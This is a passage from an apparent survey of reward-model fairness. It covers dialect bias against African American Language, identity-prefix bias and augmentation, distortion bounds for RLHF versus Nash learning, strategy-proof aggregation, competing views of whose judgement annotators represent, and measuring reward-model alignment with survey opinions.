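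The gap measures the effect of dialect only if nothing else differs between the versions. Rewriting often changes a text's length, for instance, and many reward models favour longer answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues found in *RATE* (2024) that language models asked to change one quality of a text also change others, and that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos.

Suppose a language model rewrites dialect tweets in mainstream English and also fixes their typos. If dialect has no effect on the reward model's score but clean spelling adds 0.3 points, comparing the originals with the rewrites will show a gap of 0.3 in favour of mainstream English. Reber and colleagues have the language model rewrite each rewrite back into the original style, then compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so the 0.3 cancels out. This works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions,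 and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute being tested. The first condition is doubtful for dialect, because a language model may write worse in a dialect it has rarely seen.

Researchers also need to check that rewriting a text in another dialect hasn't changed its meaning. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when the meanings are similar. Rule-based dialect versions had a similarity above 0.98 with the originals, and tweets in African American Language had a similarity of 0.92 with human rewrites in standard English, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. This check rules out large changes in meaning but can miss small, important ones.

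A reward model's familiarity with a dialect is hard to control for. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, so a reward model may react to it as it would to any unusual text. Adding mainstream English versions with typos or unusual wording to a test would help show whether the model reacts to the dialect itself or to its rarity.

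Finally, the prompt should stay the same, because scores under different prompts aren't on a common scale.

### Seventeen reward models and African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on paired texts in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the US and Canada, and White Mainstream English (WME), the paper's term for standard American English. Twelve were ordinary reward models. The other five were language models trained by direct preference optimisation. These score an answer by how much more likely that training made it.

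The main texts came from RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The researchers removed examples that contained code, which left 1,843. They translated the prompts and answers into AAL with ten rules for grammar, such as dropping "is", and ten for spelling that reflects pronunciation.

The developers of both sets of rules had already tested them with AAL speakers. A majority of three speakers judged each grammar rule's results acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated texts translated with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

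Some of the translations into African American Language (AAL) are clearly poor. One answer includes the line "Let's celebrate divusity and lift eat otha up". Another originally gave the result of 45 divided by 9 as 5, but its translation ends "divided ba 9 5". One reward model then preferred the wrong answer, 22.5. The translation had dropped "is" and left two numbers side by side, so the model's choice may be due more to the translation than to the dialect. On a dialect classifier, the average AAL score of the better answers rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after translation, while AAL texts written by people scored 0.39.

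All 17 models ranked the translated answers less accurately than the originals. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. The most accurate model on WME fell from 89% to 85% accuracy. In one example, a model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the prompt and refusal were in AAL, it preferred the answer "1234".

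Ordinary rewording can cause a drop of this size. When a language model paraphrased RewardBench texts in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a conventionally trained reward model lost 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the type of task. The models and texts differ from those in the dialect study, so dialect may still have an effect of its own. But without a paraphrased WME version, the dialect study can't show that AAL specifically caused the 4-point drop.

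Some evidence from language models suggests that the unusualness of the text does not fully explain the problem. Yang found that wording reasoning problems in AAL lowered models' accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character changes and translations into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. The experiment measured how well models solve problems, so a reward model may react differently.

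The accuracy figures also depend on labels for the original WME texts. Mire and colleagues assume that the better answer in WME is still better after translation into AAL. The drop in accuracy shows that the models change some of their choices when the dialect changes, which is a defect if the translation preserved everything that matters. It doesn't measure how often the models agree with AAL speakers, because no AAL speakers chose between the translated answers.

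### Which dialect gets the higher score

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two dialects directly. In this table, a positive $d$ means a preference for WME:

| Texts compared | Range of $d$ across 17 models | Models with a significant preference |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench texts and their AAL translations | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 for WME |
| Human-written AAL and WME texts | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 for WME, 9 for AAL |
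| Answers to WME prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 for WME |
| Answers to AAL prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 for WME |

The penalty for AAL is medium to large on the translated texts but not consistent on the 2,365 human-written pairs. On those pairs, five of the 12 ordinary reward models scored WME higher, five scored AAL higher and two showed no clear difference. The human-written pairs were mostly tweets, and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt, which rarely occurs in reward model training. This could explain part of the difference between the translated and human-written results.

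The direction of rewriting may also explain some of the difference between the two results. The AAL version is the rewrite in the RewardBench pairs, while in most of the human-written pairs the original is an AAL tweet and the WME version is the rewrite. If rewriting makes a text less natural, the RewardBench test is biased against AAL and the human-written test is biased against WME. The true preference could lie between the two results.

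The last two rows compare answers to the same prompt, so they avoid the problem of scale. The average $d$ in favour of WME was 0.62 for WME prompts and 0.57 for AAL prompts. Writing the prompt in AAL therefore did little to reduce the reward models' preference for WME answers. During training, this preference would push a policy towards WME answers for both kinds of user. However, the answers were machine translations, so some of the push could be against awkward spelling.

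Yang tested ten newer reward models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Each model scored a fixed answer to each of 1,200 reasoning problems, with the problem written once in AAL and once in standard English. The differences were small, with effect sizes of at most 0.25, and varied by topic. On average, the models scored answers to programming problems higher when the problem was in standard English, and answers to logic and planning problems higher when it was in AAL. The difference for mathematics wasn't significant.

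This is consistent with the preference for WME answers, because the answer's dialect never changed. Most of the differences may be harmless in training, since GRPO and similar algorithms cancel any bonus that all answers to a prompt share.

Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts scored higher on average than those found only in standard texts. The penalty on whole AAL answers therefore can't simply be the sum of penalties on individual words, so removing dialect words from a list of disfavoured vocabulary probably wouldn't fix it.

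### Academic fields as demographic groups

Comparing scores on paired texts can't detect unfairness that arises because groups ask different questions, so *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* compares each group's average score on different texts. The eight demographic groups in its results are academic fields: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance.

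The researchers took 2,000 papers per field from arXiv, an online research repository. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and eight reward models scored the paper's real abstract as the answer. They assumed that all the abstracts were equally good because experts had written them, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

They tested this with analysis of variance, which compares the variation between group averages with the variation inside groups. The result, $F$, should be close to 1 if the groups differ only by chance. It ranged from 70 to 518. With 16,000 abstracts, even modest differences produce a large $F$, so the share of variance that the field accounts for is more informative. For $k$ groups and $N$ texts in total, this share is

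$$\eta^2 = \frac{(k-1)F}{(k-1)F + N - k}$$

Across eight fields and 16,000 observations, field accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores in the least affected model and 18% in the most affected. In every model, scores differed significantly between most pairs of fields.

Subject matter could explain all of this. Physicists wrote the physics abstracts and economists wrote the economics abstracts, so the design can't separate a preference about authors from a preference about topics. A reward model that gave lower scores to text with equations would appear unfair to mathematicians. Fields also have different conventions for the length and structure of an abstract, and an abstract may be easier to guess from its title in some fields than in others. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need people from different groups to write about the same subject. Even then, every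 title creates a different prompt, so the problem of scale would remain.

The evidence in the same paper doesn't support its conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest. The paper draws this conclusion because the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest normalised gaps (the difference between the highest and lowest field averages, divided by the overall average). But reward scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score changes the normalised gap without changing which answers the model prefers. If two fields average 1 and 3, the gap is 2/2, or 100%. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 2/12, or 17%. One model had a gap of −112% because its average score was negative. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which ranked first, had a normalised gap of only 12% but the second-highest $F$.

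### Identity statements before an answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a short statement such as "I am a woman." to the start of an answer and kept the prompt the same. They trained reward models on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments that uses upvotes to determine which of two replies people preferred.

Their reward models read the prompt and both answers together. They score the text once with each answer in first place, and the order with the higher score shows which answer the model prefers. The researchers measured two effects:

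- *Auto-influence* uses the same answer twice with different statements. The winrate deviation is the share of cases in which the first statement wins, minus 0.5.
- *Cross-influence* puts different statements before the better and the worse answer. The accuracy deviation is the resulting change in how often the model picks the better one.

In the main example, they trained Llama 2 7B on replies from a legal advice forum. With identical answers, "I am a woman." beat "I am a man." 90% of the time and beat no statement 99% of the time. When the answers differed, the statements had less influence:

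| Before the better answer | Before the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | No statement | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 85% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 70% |
| No statement | "I am a woman." | 61% |

A 90% win rate shows that the preference is consistent, but it could still be weak. The accuracies better indicate its strength. Swapping the two gender statements changed accuracy by 15 points, so gender affected the result in a substantial minority of cases, while content determined most of the others. Similarly, "I am black." beat "I am white." 79% of the time when the answers were identical.

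These preferences seem to come mainly from the training data. Before preference training, the language models differed in their preferences. After training on Reddit data, they generally favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial statements. Models trained on HH-RLHF, whose answers are machine-generated, usually preferred no statement, and among the racial statements they tended to favour "white" over "black". Such an introduction may sound normal in a Reddit reply but odd from a chatbot. Comparing a statement with no statement therefore partly measures whether the model favours self-introductions, so comparing two groups is more informative about bias.

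A reward model that favours "I am black." could still penalise AAL. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes experiments by Hofmann and others in which language models portrayed African Americans positively when the text named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. However, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and that models showed more bias when they compared two texts directly than when they rated each alone. If reward models behave similarly, reading both answers together may have increased the effects in the prefix study.

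### Training a reward model to ignore the statements

To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each preference pair, put randomly chosen statements before the answers, and kept the original choice as the label. A statement then appears before winning and losing answers equally often, so it no longer helps predict the choice. This data augmentation requires no new raters.

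In Llama 2 7B, the treatment substantially reduced the effect of the statements on accuracy. When the answers were identical, the model's preference between "woman" and "man" fell to near zero, but it now clearly preferred answers with no statement. Accuracy on the original pairs stayed close to that of the untreated model. Training on racial statements also reduced the effect of gender statements, and vice versa, though less than training on the matching statements did. The main drawback was that the treatment needed a much larger training set.

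Wu and colleagues reduced sensitivity to rewording in a related way, by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On chat tasks, their changes to the texts then lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 15.3 before. But accuracy on the unchanged chat texts also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%, and on safety tasks it fell considerably, from 84.6% to 78.9%.

Augmentation assumes the statement shouldn't affect anyone's choice. This is reasonable for most legal advice, but less so for questions about what it is like to be a woman in a male-dominated job. Extending the method to statements in the prompt would be riskier, because a user's background can change which answer is best. A student who mentions having little money may need to hear about the Pell Grant, and a reward model trained to ignore that fact would serve the student worse.

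### When low scores don't mean wrong predictions

Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 points from every answer in AAL. If both answers to a prompt are in AAL, the penalty cancels out, and the model's agreement rate with AAL speakers on such pairs could still be 100%. But the penalty would do harm, because a policy trained on the scores would learn to avoid the dialect, and a filter with a fixed cut-off would reject more AAL answers. Mire and colleagues also describe a representational harm, in which the technology treats AAL and its speakers as deficient.

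A reward model can also give a language higher scores while judging its answers less accurately. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four reward models score the same content in 23 languages, using translations that people had made and checked. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between the amount of text and the score. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Ukrainian users would therefore get slightly less accurate rankings and a much weaker safety filter.

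In these results, unfamiliar text scored higher in some comparisons and lower in others. Across languages, scores rose as text became less probable under the base model. Within a single language, however, less probable answers to chat prompts usually scored lower. An unfamiliar dialect could therefore raise or lower a score, so researchers have to measure the effect for each dialect and task.

A reward model that favours WME answers even when the prompt is in AAL may be accurately predicting what AAL speakers prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Finch and others in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English, including for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. If most AAL speakers feel this way, the reward model predicts their choices correctly but still steers conversations away from AAL. It would also fail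 the speakers who do want answers in AAL. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting human-written preference data in both dialects. If AAL speakers chose between those answers, researchers could measure the dialect penalty and the group's agreement rate on the same texts.

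## Whether pooled training serves people well on average

Dialect penalties and low agreement rates are problems for particular groups. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang instead examined whether pooled training produces a policy that is good for people on average. They proved that it can do very badly in the worst case, and that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the best possible guarantee. A 2026 reply showed that the worst results for pooled training depend on a mismatch in the data. Other researchers doubt that the average is the right target.

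### How much choices conceal

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and picks answer $x$ over answer $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the choice temperature, not the weight on the KL penalty. When $\beta$ is higher, people more reliably pick the answer they value more. At $\beta = 4.6$, a person picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99% of the time.

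The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 2 means people may get only half the benefit they could have had.

The Pell Grant example, with new numbers, shows the size of such a loss. Suppose 85 of 100 students have high incomes and give the answer without aid information a utility of 0.1. The other 15 have low incomes and give the answer that mentions the grant a utility of 1. All other utilities are 0. At $\beta = 4.6$, high-income students pick the answer without aid information 61% of the time, and low-income students pick it 1% of the time. That answer wins 52% of all choices, so pooled training ranks it first. But its average utility is only 0.085, while the answer that mentions the grant averages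 0.15, about 1.8 times as much.

The low-income students care ten times as much, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 11), because the logistic function flattens as preferences get stronger. Weak preferences therefore have more influence per unit of utility than strong ones, by a factor of at most

$$K = \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

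The numerator is the influence per unit of the weakest preferences, and the denominator is the influence per unit of the strongest. $K$ is 2.34 at $\beta = 4.6$ and about $\beta/2$ for large $\beta$.

Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below $K$ if each rater makes only one comparison, however many raters there are. In one example, there are 100 answers, one of which is special. About 19% of people give the special answer a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while the other 81% give the special answer 0 and the rest 0.1. With the right proportions, every pair of answers splits 50–50, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special. A method can only guess, and it will nearly always pick one of the other answers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others 0.081, a ratio of 2.3.

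Asking each rater for more comparisons doesn't automatically help. The same limit applies to any method that never favours an answer that loses a majority vote to every other answer, which includes most sensible voting rules. Other kinds of data might avoid this limit. Halpern and colleagues mention recording how long raters take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel, and asking them to pick the best of three answers instead of two.

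### The worst cases for pooled training

Gölz and colleagues compared reward-model training with Nash learning in two settings, one where the policy may change freely and one where a KL limit keeps it near the reference model. They show that a fixed limit is equivalent to the usual KL penalty. In their analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as reward-model training.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
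|---|---|---|
| RLHF with one reward model | Between about $\beta$ and order $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$, or unbounded |
| Nash learning | $K$, or about $\beta/2$ | $K$, or about $\beta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | $K$, or about $\beta/2$ | $K$, or about $\beta/2$ |

Without a KL limit, RLHF moves to the answer with the highest Borda count, which compares each answer with the whole pool rather than with the best answer. The proof therefore has to include the factor $K$ twice, once for comparing the winner with the pool and once for comparing the best answer with the pool, which gives an upper bound of $K^2$. At $\beta = 4.6$ this bound is 5.5, which guarantees people at least 1/5.5, or 18%, of the achievable utility, compared with 43% under Nash learning.

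The KL limit causes a different problem. Suppose 96% of people love answer C (utility 1), mildly like answer A (0.22) and get nothing from answer B. The other 4% want only B. Developers collect comparisons from a strong model that nearly always writes C, so people rarely compare A with B and usually prefer C to either. At $\beta = 4.6$, B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.6%, because the 4% who want B choose it almost every time. The reward model therefore scores B slightly above A.

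This does harm only if the policy can't learn to write C. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps the policy from learning to write it, and the policy has to choose between A and B. It picks B, with an average utility of 0.04, over A, with 0.21, which is a fivefold loss. At $\beta = 10$, a similar population produces a loss of more than 600-fold. But people with a $\beta$ of 10 would pick the worst possible answer over the best only once in 22,000 tries, and it is hard to imagine real raters being so consistent.

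The distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed $\beta$ if developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this also matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### How Nash learning works

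Nash learning, which Munos and others proposed, does away with the single score per answer:

1. Developers train a preference model that reads a prompt and two answers, and predicts the share of raters who would pick the first.
2. Two policies then play a game. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the predicted margin of victory is one policy's gain and the other's loss.
3. Developers train the policy against opponents drawn from its own versions during training, aiming for a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game.
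4. Both players pay a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which a single score per answer can't represent. Per 100 raters, the Borda count gives B 110 points, A 105 and C 85, so RLHF without a KL limit always answers B, although 65% of raters prefer A to B.

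Nash learning produces a policy that answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against an opponent that always answers A, the policy loses by 30 points when it answers B and wins by 20 when it answers C. It breaks even on average because 0.2 × 30 equals 0.3 × 20. It also breaks even against an opponent that always answers B or always answers C. Halpern and colleagues describe such a mixture as a record of disagreement that the vote did not resolve.

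The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted opponent, including the one with the highest average utility. Since one comparison can overrate weak preferences by a factor of at most $K$, the equilibrium policy must have at least $1/K$ of that opponent's average utility. This guarantee holds regardless of which pairs the raters saw, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

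A good guarantee for the average doesn't protect minorities. Without a KL limit, Nash learning always gives the answer that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. In the earlier three-answer example, it would always give the 60% majority's favourite, A, which the minority ranks last, whereas the Borda count picked the minority's favourite, B. Developers who switch to Nash learning for its better worst-case guarantee could therefore leave a minority worse off.

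Near-duplicate answers also remain a problem. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't disturb the equilibrium, but adding a nearly identical one can, no matter how similar it is.

### The 2026 reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defended RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

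The reply changes the setup by analysing RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off scores beyond a set range, and by limiting how far the answers in the preference data may differ from those of the reference model. The limit, $B$, is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the preference data and its frequency under the reference model. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime, the distortion is $\beta B$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. When the preference data and the reference model have the same distribution of answers, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

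Because $B$ is a logarithm, it stays fairly small even when the mismatch is substantial. $B$ is about 3 if an answer is 20 times as common in the preference data as in the reference model's output, and about 6 if it is 400 times as common.

The two papers are consistent. In the exponential example, answer C dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the reference model. The 2025 paper explicitly left the matched case as an open question, which the reply answers. The 2025 paper's lower bound of about $\beta$ for ordinary RLHF also holds in the matched case, so for large $\beta$ RLHF's worst case is still about twice as bad as that of Nash learning, a much milder criticism than exponential failure.

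The size of the mismatch depends on where developers get their comparisons. If raters compare answers written by the model about to be trained, the mismatch starts out small. It could be large if developers use a public dataset such as PRISM, which has answers from 21 models, to train a policy that writes quite differently. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the resulting loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

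Both papers assume that choices reflect utilities in a known way, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) questions this, because near-even choices may mean that raters weren't paying attention rather than that their preferences were weak. Suppose a rater would pick the best answer over the worst 99% of the time, but reads only half the pairs and guesses on the rest. They would pick the best answer about 75% of the time, which at $\beta = 4.6$ looks like a utility difference of 0.23 when the true difference is 1. If one group of raters is more tired or hasty than another, its preferences will look weaker than they are. The paper proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate preferences from attention.

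### Extending the guarantee to groups

An average over everyone can hide a bad result for one group, so Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, asked whether every group could have the same guarantee at once. If the groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning separately for each. But real groups do overlap, and a user who is a woman, over 65 and a nurse will get only one answer. Training a policy for each combination of memberships could require up to $2^K$ policies, where $K$ is now the number of groups. Ten groups could require 1,024 policies, most with hardly any data.

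Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the probabilities for the user's groups, collects one comparison from the user and updates those groups' probabilities. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most the same factor $K$ as before, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is larger for small groups. Reaching the same error for a group that makes up 5% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons, counted across all users, as for a group that makes up half.

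Knowing a user's group can also remove the conflict. If half the users want only A and the other half only B, any policy that treats them alike has an average utility of 0.5. A policy that uses each user's group can reach 1. The gain disappears if the listed groups are unrelated to people's tastes, and Brodkey and colleagues show that the worst-case factor then can't be improved.

The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group got about 93% of its achievable utility (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (a distortion of 1.28). Choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all the answers a language model could write. The method also needs to know which groups each user belongs to, during both training and use, and people may not want to disclose this.

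### Combining preferences without rewarding lies

All these guarantees assume honest raters, but pooled training gives raters reasons to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which lying never helps a rater. It assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the policy makes a series of choices, each between two answers.

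Their simplest rule is a random dictatorship, in which the system picks a rater at random for each choice and does what that rater would do. Raters have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are picked, and then telling the truth gets them their favourite. More generally, lying never helps under any rule that settles each choice by a separate vote, provided that extra votes for an answer never lower its chances. Such a vote records only which answer people prefer, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The median rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly limits the effect of exaggeration. In the setting they analyse, the policy depends on whether the median weight for each feature is positive or negative, and a rater who overstates a preference without changing its direction doesn't make the result worse.

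Honesty lowers utility because these votes ignore how strongly people feel. If 80% of students are high-income and 20% are low-income, the Pell Grant would come up in a fifth of conversations under a random dictatorship. With a coin flip, it would come up in half, and average utility would be higher. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the worst-case distortion of a random dictatorship is unbounded. But their four datasets of human choices did not generally show the damaging pattern, in which a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way.

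They also proved that pooled training gives every rater the same expected welfare as picking a random rater for each choice and copying their decision. If raters choose without errors, they therefore have no reason to lie. This is compatible with the incentive to misreport under the Borda count because the two results concern different policies. In the welfare result, the policy chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, so a 73–27 split among raters stays close to 73–27 in its answers. Reinforcement learning usually pushes the policy much further towards the higher-scoring answer, and then a few false votes can change the winner.

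A developer who cares more about harm than lies can maximise average utility while setting a floor for each rater. The solution gives extra weight only to raters who would otherwise fall below their floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated this with preferences fitted to 2,387 raters in Community Alignment. Pooled training, a random dictatorship and plain maximisation of the average each left some raters worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The floors prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from a small number of raters with unusual preferences. The simulation reduced every answer to 15 features, so it may miss other reasons why people objected to an answer.

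### Whose judgement the raters represent

A floor is one alternative to average utility, and multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them is another. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first answer has the higher product. Mathematics can't settle which of these goals is right. That depends partly on why developers ask raters for their choices.

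Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons for using raters' judgments. Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer. On this view, developers should pick raters who judge as they would, treat disagreement as noise, and overrule raters who make mistakes. A group whose tastes differ from the designers' shouldn't get extra weight, and low agreement with that group isn't a fault in the reward model. Coyne puts InstructGPT under this model because OpenAI screened its raters for agreement with its own researchers.

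The case for extending this approach, in which the company makes the decisions, is strongest for matters like tone. No fact makes a cheerful chatbot better than a formal one, and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. The approach also keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame its raters for the results of its own decisions.

Under the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't. If the question is factual, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, developers should choose raters for their expertise, and a majority vote is often reasonable. If 11 raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 92% of the time. Questions about harm may need a wider range of people than a proportional sample, because the people an answer would hurt are often the ones who notice the harm. This is a good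 reason to give low-income students more than their 15% share when raters judge advice on paying for college.

Raters' judgments can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether a word is offensive. Developers then need a representative sample, and should record the percentage on each side instead of only the majority view. Sampling skew is then a measurement error, and the natural correction is to reweight groups to match the population. Average utility also fits this case most easily, because the distortion papers treat choices as imperfect evidence of what benefits people.

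Under the authority model, raters' decisions count because of whom they represent. Coyne compares raters to a "mini-legislature", which developers should select at random from the population and obey even when they disagree with it. On this view, a fair vote can be binding even if another answer would have produced more utility. The case for the model is strongest in political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, because a few employees of one company have no obvious right to decide that for everyone.

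Whoever has the authority to decide must still choose how much each group should count. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. If the same 15% of students lose on grants, rent and part-time work, giving them extra weight is easier to defend. *Group Robust Preference Optimization* gives priority to the groups with the worst losses, and Coyne reads it as an example of this approach because it justifies that priority on grounds of equal treatment.

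One objection is that nobody elected the raters and the company still writes the questions. Coyne replies that institutions can delegate power to bodies they don't control, as governments do with independent agencies. This works only if the company leaves the raters independent. If it advertises public input but removes raters for disagreeing with its staff, it keeps control while appearing to share responsibility.

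Coyne recommends separate training procedures for different qualities, so that designers might decide tone, experts might judge accuracy, and a representative panel might settle political questions. A policy still has to trade off these qualities within a single answer. Somebody must set the weights, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same choice between designers, evidence and representatives again.

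## Whose opinions and choices reward models agree with

Developers need to know whose judgements the finished reward model reproduces. Some researchers compare its scores with the opinions people give in surveys, while others compare its choices between answers with people's choices. Two studies from 2025 that used these approaches seem to disagree about which groups reward models favour, partly because they measured this differently.

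### Turning scores into opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models, mostly from 2023. The main comparison used OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to 493 questions from Pew Research surveys. It divides respondents into 60 groups by 12 characteristics, including age, income, religion and political party. For each answer option, Elle had the reward model score a text containing the question, its list of options and that option as the chosen answer.

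A group's answers to a question form a distribution, such as 40% for one option and 30% for the next. To get a distribution from the scores, Elle used the softmax function:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the score of option $c$ for question $q$. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The alignment between a reward model and a group is then

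$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D(q)}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D(q)$ is the distance between the two distributions and $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance. A value of 1 is a perfect match. For options with a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many people would have to change their answer and by how many steps. For PRISM, whose answers have no such order, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance. This is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

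On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. But the order of the groups was similar across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. Alignment was highest with people from the American South who had little formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

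The models agreed more about some characteristics than others. The correlation between their rankings was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. With only two groups to rank, a correlation of 0.05 means that five models put one group first and two put the other first. On PRISM, the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

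Elle also ran a Friedman test, which checks whether the models agree on the ranking more than chance would allow. The statistic was 295.7 (p < 0.001). For seven models and 60 groups, this is equivalent to the mean correlation of 0.67, so it isn't separate evidence. The paper gives nearly the same statistic for PRISM, which has different participants and groups, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

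### How the scale of the scores affects alignment

Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, but it is sensitive to the size of the differences. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four options of an ordered question. Four imaginary reward models would get these results:

| Order of the scores | Gap between neighbouring options | Softmax distribution | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
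| Same as the group's | 0.4 | 41%, 28%, 19%, 12% | 0.98 |
| Same as the group's | 5 | 99%, 1%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 |
| Reversed | 0.01 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.83 |
| Reversed | 5 | 0%, 0%, 1%, 99% | 0.34 |

The third model ranks the opinions in the reverse of the group's order, but it gets a better result than the second model, which ranks them correctly. This is because the third model's scores are so close together that softmax turns them into a nearly uniform distribution.

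Real reward models differ in scale by more than this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared reward models' scores for sentences about 60 occupations that differed only in the pronoun's gender. The average gap was 0.002 for ArmoRM and 27 for Eurus. Softmax would turn the first gap into an almost exactly even split and the second into near certainty. Neither model was among Elle's seven, but differences in scale could explain much of the range from 0.732 to 0.930.

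With Bradley-Terry training, a score gap of 1 between two answers predicts a 73–27 split between raters, so the scale isn't entirely arbitrary. However, some reward models learn from ratings instead of choices, and ArmoRM combines 19 separate ratings into its score. Survey options such as "a somewhat good thing" are also very different from the long answers that reward models usually learn from, so the predicted splits may not hold for them.

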